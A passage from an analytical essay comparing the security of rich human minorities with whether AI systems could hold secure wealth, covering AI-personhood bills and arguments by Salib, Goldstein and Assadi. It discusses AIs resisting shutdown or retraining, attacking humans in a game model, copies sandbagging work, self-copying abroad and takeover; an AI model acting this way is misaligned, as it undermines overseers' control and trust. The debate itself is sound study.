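This does not show that people exaggerate these groups out of fear. The same Americans thought that 34 per cent of adults were left-handed, about three times the true figure, and black Americans overestimated the black population by more than other people did. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and concluded that people who are unsure of a percentage move their guess towards the middle, so they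 overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. This tendency explained the errors far better than attitudes to particular groups did.

People's tendency to shift their estimates towards 50 per cent may not fully explain why they overestimate minorities. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, found that British adults seriously overestimated the number of Muslims but were fairly accurate about vegetarians, who are also a small group. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, describe experiments that asked people to estimate the proportions of black and white faces in sets they were shown. When 45 per cent of the faces were black, the average estimate was above 50 per cent, which a shift towards the middle cannot explain. Kardosh and Sklar think that minorities also stand out in perception and memory.

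News coverage, as well as personal contact, may make a group seem larger than it is. In *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked 866 Americans how many people of colour lived in areas of different sizes, including their neighbourhood, their city and the country. White respondents who had people of colour in their social circle were more likely to overestimate the number in their neighbourhood and city. Such contact made almost no difference to estimates for the country, but respondents who saw more news coverage of people of colour were more likely to overestimate the national number. The survey cannot show that the coverage caused the error, but it weakens the argument that a minority is safe because most people never deal with it.

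It is doubtful that these errors make people more hostile. In seven experiments reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) told Americans how many immigrants there really were. People lowered their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes. Hostility may instead lead people to exaggerate a group's size. Kardosh and Sklar report an experiment in which people who learned a minority's true numbers became more supportive of policies to promote diversity, but that doesn't mean they became less hostile.

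People can also underestimate a minority's wealth. *The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income* finds that Americans think Asian Americans earn less than they actually do. But people are less likely to overlook the wealth of a group with famous companies. Tata and Godrej are household names in India, so the Parsis' security cannot depend on other Indians being unaware of their success.

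### Comparing small minorities

If small size protected minorities by itself, the smallest groups should have been the safest. The table lists approximate shares of the national population for communities discussed earlier.

| Community | Share of population (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parsis in India, 2011 | 0.005 | Secure since 1947 |
| Japanese Americans, 1940 | 0.1 | Targeted seizure in 1942 |
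| Lebanese in Ghana, 1969 | 0.1 | Partial expulsion |
| Lebanese in Senegal, recent | 0.1–0.2 | Secure since 1960 |
| Asians in Uganda, 1969 | 0.8 | Expulsion in 1972 |
| Jews in Germany, 1933 | 0.8 | Seizure and genocide |
| Asians in Kenya, 1962 | 2 | Stayed in reduced numbers; looting in 1982 |
| Jews in the United States, recent | 2 | Secure since 1945 |
| Chinese in Indonesia, 1998 | 3 | Mass violence |
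| Chinese in Thailand, recent | 10 or more | Stayed |

The table shows no such pattern. Asians made up more than twice as large a share of the population in Kenya as in Uganda, but Uganda expelled them and Kenya did not. The Lebanese were about as small a minority in Ghana as in Senegal, but fared very differently in the two countries. The Parsis of Zanzibar lost their place there even though they numbered only a few hundred.

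A minority that is small nationally can be large in one city. Parsis were once nearly a tenth of Bombay's population, and they are now less than half of one per cent of Mumbai's. All three attacks on them happened when their share of the city was much higher than it is today, which gives some support to the idea that small size protects them. But the attacks stopped after 1921, when Parsis were still several per cent of the city, so the later decline in their share cannot have ended the attacks.

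Small size probably matters a little once the other conditions are in place. In India, where Parsis have equal citizenship and include well-known nationalists, a politician would gain few votes by attacking such a small group. The government also pays for Parsis' fertility treatment, which costs it very little because there are so few of them. Ghana's Lebanese were just as easy to ignore in an election, but many of them lacked citizenship and political allies, so their small numbers made them easier to remove.

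## Whether the same conditions could protect wealth held by AI systems

Any comparison between AI systems and rich minorities has to begin with what, if anything, an AI system can hold. The Lebanese of Liberia cannot own land there, but they can own a shop's goods, sign contracts and sue customers who do not pay. An AI system cannot do any of these things in its own name.

### What an AI system can own or control in 2026

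American law treats an AI system as something people own, with no rights or duties. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026), lawyers have not settled whether it counts as a product, a service or something else. No country is known to let an AI system own property. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the idea never became law.

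Several American states have tried to close off the possibility in advance. The table gives the position in the summer of 2026.

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban on legal personhood for AI, animals, objects and natural features | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Ban on AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Ban on AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | AI excluded from the legal meaning of "natural person" | Law since 2026 |
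| Oklahoma | Bill on AI consciousness and personhood | Passed the House in March 2026 |
| Missouri | Several bills, one of which would bar AI from owning property | Proposed |
| Ohio | Bill to declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood | Proposed |
| South Carolina, Washington | Similar bills | Proposed |
| Wisconsin | Bill to deny AI any legal rights, including marriage | Did not become law |

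Idaho's legislators were thinking mainly of environmentalists and animal-rights campaigners. The Missouri House still has a bill of this kind, *HB 2286*, which would stop any public body from recognising a plant, a lake, the weather or an AI as a person. Most of the newer bills are about AI alone. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", and its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, bases his argument on the Christian doctrine that God made only humans in his image.

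Missouri's Senate Bill 859 comes closest to a direct ban on AI-held wealth. Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that the bill would bar AI systems from holding title to real estate, intellectual property or digital assets, and from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company.

The four laws already in force change little for now because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. The laws do not address whether software may run a company. Such a company would be a legal person and could own property, even if no human made its decisions. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law might even allow a company to continue with no human members, though other lawyers disagree.

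An AI system can already control money without owning it. A program that has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, and other people sent it tokens that were for a time worth millions. The chatbot legally owned none of this. A trust can also set money aside for an AI system's use, but a human or corporate trustee holds the title. AI systems therefore own none of the wealth they hold today, and they control it only as long as some person or company lets them.

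### Salib and Goldstein: trade instead of war

The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this arrangement is dangerous for people as well as for AI systems because it pushes the two sides towards violence. They argue that giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue would reduce the risk. They have in mind future systems of roughly human ability that plan ahead and have goals partly at odds with those of their makers.

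The company that owns an AI system gains nothing when the system pursues its own goals, so the company has reason to switch it off or retrain it. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a game between humans and an AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

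| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever the AI does, the humans gain by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty would not solve it because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce the treaty.

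Courts can, however, enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than either could have gained by attacking at the start, so both have a reason not to attack. Property rights matter because an AI gains nothing from a contract if its owner can take the proceeds, as owners can today.

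This result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out the discounting of later gains and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. With their own numbers it could prevent cooperation altogether. If each exchange is worth *d* times the one before it, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If each exchange were worth 0.1 per cent less than the last, endless trade would be worth only 3,000, less than the gain from attacking. Frequent trade makes the condition easier to meet. At a discount of 5 per cent a year, about 86 exchanges a year are enough.

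Even then, peace depends on what each side expects. If the humans think the AI is about to attack, they are still better off attacking than waiting. Salib and Goldstein accept this and value legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to trade.

In their game, the humans also have only two options, destroying the AI or trading with it. They cannot impose a special tax or force it to sell half its shares, which are the harms an owner of AI-held wealth would have most reason to expect. Salib and Goldstein do consider ruinous taxes. They answer that foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. This is true of most countries in most years, but in the 1970s Nigeria made foreigners sell many of their businesses and shares and went on trading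 with foreign companies.

The argument also requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse than you at the job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might hire people for the same reason. If it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to do without them.

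### Assadi: the fear of being next

A second argument for secure property does not depend on people being useful. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi says the other 49 American states could change the Constitution to seize the property of Alaskans, which he values at about $1 trillion, and would win a war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would fear being next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those whose property was never taken would find less to buy.

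Assadi uses this mainly to argue that AI systems would spare human property. If AIs own things under the same laws as people, they will not want to show that those laws can be set aside. He admits that the argument fails if one system suddenly overtakes everyone else, since it would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance of explosive, self-sustaining improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. He also considers whether AIs might coordinate well enough to rob people without fearing one another, but thinks they would still face hidden information and promises they could not enforce.

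His main evidence is Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized farmers' crops and banned private trade. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. There was also a civil war, so the policy cannot account for the whole decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone. Their failure is good evidence that abolishing property is ruinous, but we can learn little from it about taking the property of a single group.

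States have often robbed one group while other owners felt safe. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses and the debts owed to them. Christian landowners did not conclude that they would be next. Their representatives had just granted the king a large tax, and many historians think he agreed to the expulsion in return. In Germany after 1933, non-Jewish businessmen bought Jewish firms cheaply and kept them. White farmers in California kept planting in 1942 after the government removed their Japanese American neighbours.

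Portugal is a partial exception. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Inquisition, which imprisoned merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and took their assets. Their creditors could not recover their loans, so foreign merchants, who could not easily tell which of their customers would be arrested next, became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. In England and California, by contrast, everyone knew who belonged to the targeted group, which suggests that fear spreads when it is unclear who could become a victim.

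This makes it doubtful that Assadi's argument also shows AI-held wealth would be safe from people. If a government seized the savings of AI systems, a human shopkeeper would have little reason to think he was next, because people and programs are very easy to tell apart. The law also already allows only humans and their organisations to own things, so enforcing it would not break any promise that human owners rely on.

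The argument is stronger where human and AI wealth are mixed. Suppose an AI system controls a company that also has human shareholders, borrows from a pension fund and owes money to its suppliers. A government that seized the company would hurt all of them, and investors in other companies that use AI to make decisions would wonder how much automation would put those companies at risk of seizure too. An AI system's wealth would therefore be safer in shares of hundreds of ordinary firms than in an account labelled as its own.

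### Filan's objections

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asks why productive AIs would protect people who no longer produce anything. He suggests that property rights encourage work and investment, but that this is no reason to extend them to owners who do neither. If AIs distinguished between useful and useless owners, a useful AI would have nothing to fear. Assadi replies that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete and want to live on its savings, so it would be unwise to establish that useless owners can lose everything.

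This reply is weaker when humans are the ones who might seize the property. People also expect to grow old and stop working, but pensions and relatives protect them, and they do not expect to become outdated software. So a voter could support taking the savings of retired AI models without putting her own pension at risk.

Filan also points out that an AI could run copies of itself on the computers it seizes, whereas the Americans who conquered Alaska could not copy themselves to fill the land. Assadi answers that computers are much easier to break than land, so AIs under threat could destroy the machines and leave nothing to steal. That prospect would deter others from seizing data centres, but not shares, bonds or land, which would remain after their owner was gone.

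A different problem, raised on AXRP, is that future AIs might see people the way people see animals. People do not respect animals' property, or usually their lives. Assadi says that people, unlike animals, can understand an offer and keep a bargain. He compares people and advanced AIs to an ice-cream seller and Amazon. The seller may never understand how Amazon works, but Amazon does not rob him. This comparison assumes a state that would stop Amazon if it tried to rob him.

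Filan then suggests that a single breach could set off others. Perhaps no AI has a good reason to rob people, but each has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, and afterwards the others have less reason to hold back. If there were 100 such AIs and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AIs would police one another. The same arithmetic applies to AI-held wealth, since any of nearly 200 governments might be the first to seize it.

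The most important exchange for AI-held wealth is about partial seizures. Assadi argues that conquerors seldom take all of a people's property, and that Americans acted against their own interests when they did. He contrasts President Andrew Jackson, who drove the Cherokees from their land, with Thomas Jefferson, who wanted to teach them modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Filan objects that Jefferson's plan also took most of the land. Assadi agrees and says the plan was economically rational, though he does not call it just.

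Assadi also expects wars, revolutions and some expropriation to continue in a world with AI. His argument is about extinction and total seizure, and he puts the risk of such a catastrophe at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if people follow his advice and perhaps twice that if they do not. But a community that lost half its land would still have suffered a targeted seizure on the five-step scale, so his theory does not predict that either human or AI property will be secure by that standard.

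The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people cannot rely on owning capital to keep their power in an economy that AIs run. Europe's landed nobility shows how owners could lose power. Many noble families kept their estates through the nineteenth century, but power moved to people who ran factories, banks and mass political parties, and heavy taxes later broke up many of the estates. If ownership without a productive role offers so little protection, the AIs that do the work may be in a stronger position than people who merely own shares. But an AI allowed only to keep savings would be as exposed as a landowner with no productive role.

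### Standing in court

An AI owner today has neither equality nor enforcement, two of the three parts of the rule of law. It cannot sue a thief, a bank that freezes its account or a government that takes its money. Its developer breaks no law by resetting it and keeping the contents of its wallet.

The law already allows owners that are neither human nor conscious. Corporations own property, make contracts and sue in their own names, and the US Constitution protects their property from seizure without compensation. Indian law also treats some Hindu deities as legal persons, who own temple land and sue through human representatives. In 2019 India's Supreme Court awarded the disputed holy site at Ayodhya to the god Rama, who was a party to the case.

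But many people have a reason to defend both kinds of owner. Shareholders lose money when a government seizes their company, and worshippers can vote against a government that seizes religious property. AI Frontiers similarly argues that punishment affects a corporation because its managers and investors fear the consequences. An AI that owned property for itself would have the legal form of a corporation without the people who usually defend one.

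Equal rules could make up for some of this. As in India, a general law against uncompensated seizure protects a minority best when powerful members of the majority own the same kinds of property. Such a law would protect an AI system's land, bonds and ordinary shares much better than its advanced chips or AI model files, which few voters own.

AI systems may also never be offered equal rules. Salib and Goldstein want to attach special duties to AI property. For example, an AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without supervision. They want penalties to reflect how far a breach moves the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if the breach harmed nobody. There are good reasons for such rules, but they would put AI systems that own property under a separate legal code, which officials could use to take an AI's property for conduct that is legal for everyone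 else.

### Growth that leaves workers behind

Economic growth explains little of why the three communities were secure, and it could help AI systems that own wealth even less, because AI might make a country much richer while lowering the pay of most of its voters.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 50 because machines now do much of the work. Most people are poorer even though the average income has doubled. The workers would also know which owners had replaced them. The conflict Bonacich describes between a minority and organised labour would then involve far more jobs than it did among Los Angeles grocery clerks.

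The majority could still come out ahead without a seizure. A 20 per cent tax on the 150 that now goes to capital would raise 30 and bring the workers' total to 80, well above the original 60. A tax on human and AI owners alike would not single out AI systems, and it would give voters a reason to leave the remaining wealth alone. Chua gives a similar explanation for why the poor in rich democracies mostly left the rich alone.

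Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about pay. They think cheap AI services could increase spending on work that only people do, and that AIs might pay people generously for jobs such as maintaining servers. But they admit many American workers never recovered from competition with China in the early 2000s. AI could make human skills obsolete within years instead of decades.

### Allies without kinship or votes

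AI systems have no relatives among the majority and did not go to school with the country's judges. They also cannot vote. One practical objection to letting them, as AI Frontiers points out, is that a company could create as many voters as it liked by copying one AI system. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about political rights.

Politicians have so far risked little by opposing AI personhood. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against it by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) gives similar results for Tennessee, where the bill passed the Senate by 26 to 6 and the House by 93 to 2. Few measures affecting a human minority's property would meet so little opposition. But legislators were denying rights that no AI had, so these votes are weak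 evidence of how they would treat AI systems that already held wealth and had human partners and creditors.

Surveys find the public less united. In 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems that could have experiences, although support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Protecting an AI's welfare is different from letting it own things. In 2021, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults about legal personhood and the right to sue, which an owner needs. About a third would grant these to a sentient AI in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any of the nine groups they asked about, which included corporations.

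Human co-owners could give an AI some of the protection that a minority gets from relatives and classmates. In Kenya, politicians who had gone into business with rich Asians had reason to oppose a general expulsion. An AI that shared ownership of its companies with pension funds and politicians' families might gain similar allies.

Partners can also profit from a seizure. Suppose an AI owns 60 per cent of a company and people own 40 per cent. If the state takes the whole company, the human shareholders lose everything and will fight. If it takes only the AI's 60 per cent and gives it to them, their holding grows by 150 per cent. Nigeria's forced share sales benefited Nigerian buyers in a somewhat similar way. Lenders and customers may be better allies than shareholders because they depend on the business surviving.

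Affection could also tie people to AI systems. Some people already regard AI companions as friends or partners, and several of the bills would ban marriage between a person and an AI. A user who loves a companion might object if somebody took its savings. But the company that runs the companion could exploit that loyalty to protect its own money.

### A small share that does not stay small

Being few in number gives AI systems that own wealth little protection, because anyone with enough chips can quickly run another thousand copies. The amount people could gain by seizing that wealth depends on the AIs' share of total wealth.

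Suppose AI systems hold 1 per cent of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 3 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of AI-held wealth to the rest is

(0.01 / 0.99) × (1.30 / 1.03)^t

This ratio is also what people would gain, relative to what they already own, if they seized all the AI-held wealth intact and divided it in proportion to their existing wealth.

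| Year | AI share of all wealth | Gain from seizing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 15 | 25% | 33% |
| 20 | 52% | 106% |

AI systems would hold half of all wealth after just under 20 years. For the first decade, people would gain little by seizing AI systems' wealth. By the twentieth year, seizing it would double what people own, a larger gain than in the earlier example based on the Chinese in Indonesia.

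How long AI systems would take to reach half depends heavily on the growth rate. At 10 per cent a year instead of 30, they would take about 70 years. Few investors have earned 30 per cent a year for two decades, though AI-held wealth could also grow through wages, or because people give AI systems more of their assets to manage. It might also hardly grow. Assadi expects that companies could train the first AI systems with property rights so that they voluntarily hand over most of their wages, or could keep a share of those wages by law.

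An AI that owns wealth would probably be in most danger in the middle of this period, when its wealth is worth taking and people still control the police, the courts and the electricity supply. Later, human owners may become the minority that needs protection. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that AIs will eventually control most property almost regardless of what people decide.

### Work that a copy can do

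AI systems differ most from human minorities in how easily they can be replaced. After Amin expelled Uganda's Asians, he could not replace their shopkeepers with equally experienced ones. A government that seized an AI's savings could start a new copy of the same model, with the same skills, and put it to work the next day.

In the earlier inequality for when restraint pays, this means the majority keeps both the loot and nearly all the benefit of the minority's work. An AI model is also a file that people can seize and copy, so it fails Jha's test for lasting complementarity.

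Experience and reputation could make an AI harder to replace. A system that has worked with a hospital for ten years may know things about its staff and patients that the original model did not. But if that knowledge is in records that the hospital can pass to a copy, it does not make the system harder to replace. Customers might also trust a particular system because of its track record, but a copy with the same abilities and records may soon earn the same trust.

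Copies could also refuse to cooperate. A new copy that learned what had happened to the last one would have reason to expect the same treatment and might work badly or hide its best ideas. The cochineal farmers of colonial Mexico had this kind of protection because their overseers could not tell neglect from bad weather. The copies would have it only until the developer found a way to detect the poor work and retrain the model.

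A threat to leave could protect an AI, as it protects a mobile trader. Someone could copy a model to another country in minutes and move its cryptocurrency just as fast, but the system would still need a data centre there and a government willing to shelter it. A model that copied itself abroad to protect its money would also be doing one of the things people most fear from AI. Salib and Goldstein think that, for human safety, AIs should have no right to reproduce freely or to keep their activities private. Without those rights, an AI could not use some of the methods that helped Lebanese families survive a seizure.

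### Whether AI property should be secure yet

Nobody had to examine the intentions of Parsis or American Jews to justify protecting their property. Many people think AI systems are different because nobody can yet be sure what a powerful one is trying to achieve. Money would let it buy computing power, hire people and influence politicians. If its aims turned out to be harmful, secure property would make it harder to stop. AI Frontiers lists this among the real risks of legal personhood, along with the danger that companies would use an AI's legal status to avoid blame for the harm it does.

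Salib and Goldstein reply to the objection that rights make little difference to systems that people can easily control, or to systems so powerful that nobody can resist them. Rights matter for the systems in between. In their model, such systems will attack if they have no rights, so rights can at worst delay the conflict, though the delay might let the AI grow stronger and make the eventual conflict worse. They propose the special duties on AI property partly to prevent this. Their reply depends on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights. If better training or closer supervision could keep these systems safe, giving them wealth would only add to the danger.

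Assadi argues that AIs without property have nothing to lose by rebelling. He also thinks that a right to wages would encourage companies to make safer systems, since only an AI that shared its maker's aims would willingly repay the cost of training it. Filan answers that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could train it to do anything else the company wanted, and would then have little need for property rights to keep it safe. Assadi replies that the values of later AIs may drift from those of the first ones.

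Commentators also disagree about timing. Assadi does not think the AI systems of early 2026 should own property, because they lack lasting desires of their own. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit, and would rather be too early than too late. AI Frontiers calls for small trials, and suggests that states worried about AI wealth could ban AI access to bank accounts or the stock market rather than every kind of legal status. The Regulatory Review also calls the state laws premature, and notes that the AI company Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as deeply uncertain.

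Early rights would be less risky if people could withdraw them, and Salib and Goldstein expect that people could. They think that if some AIs tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and legal rights would not stand in the way. This may reassure people, but an AI that owned property could conclude that its property would be safe only until some other system did something terrifying, and that a record of honest dealing might not save it. Japanese Americans were in that position after Pearl Harbor, although most of the people the army removed were American citizens.
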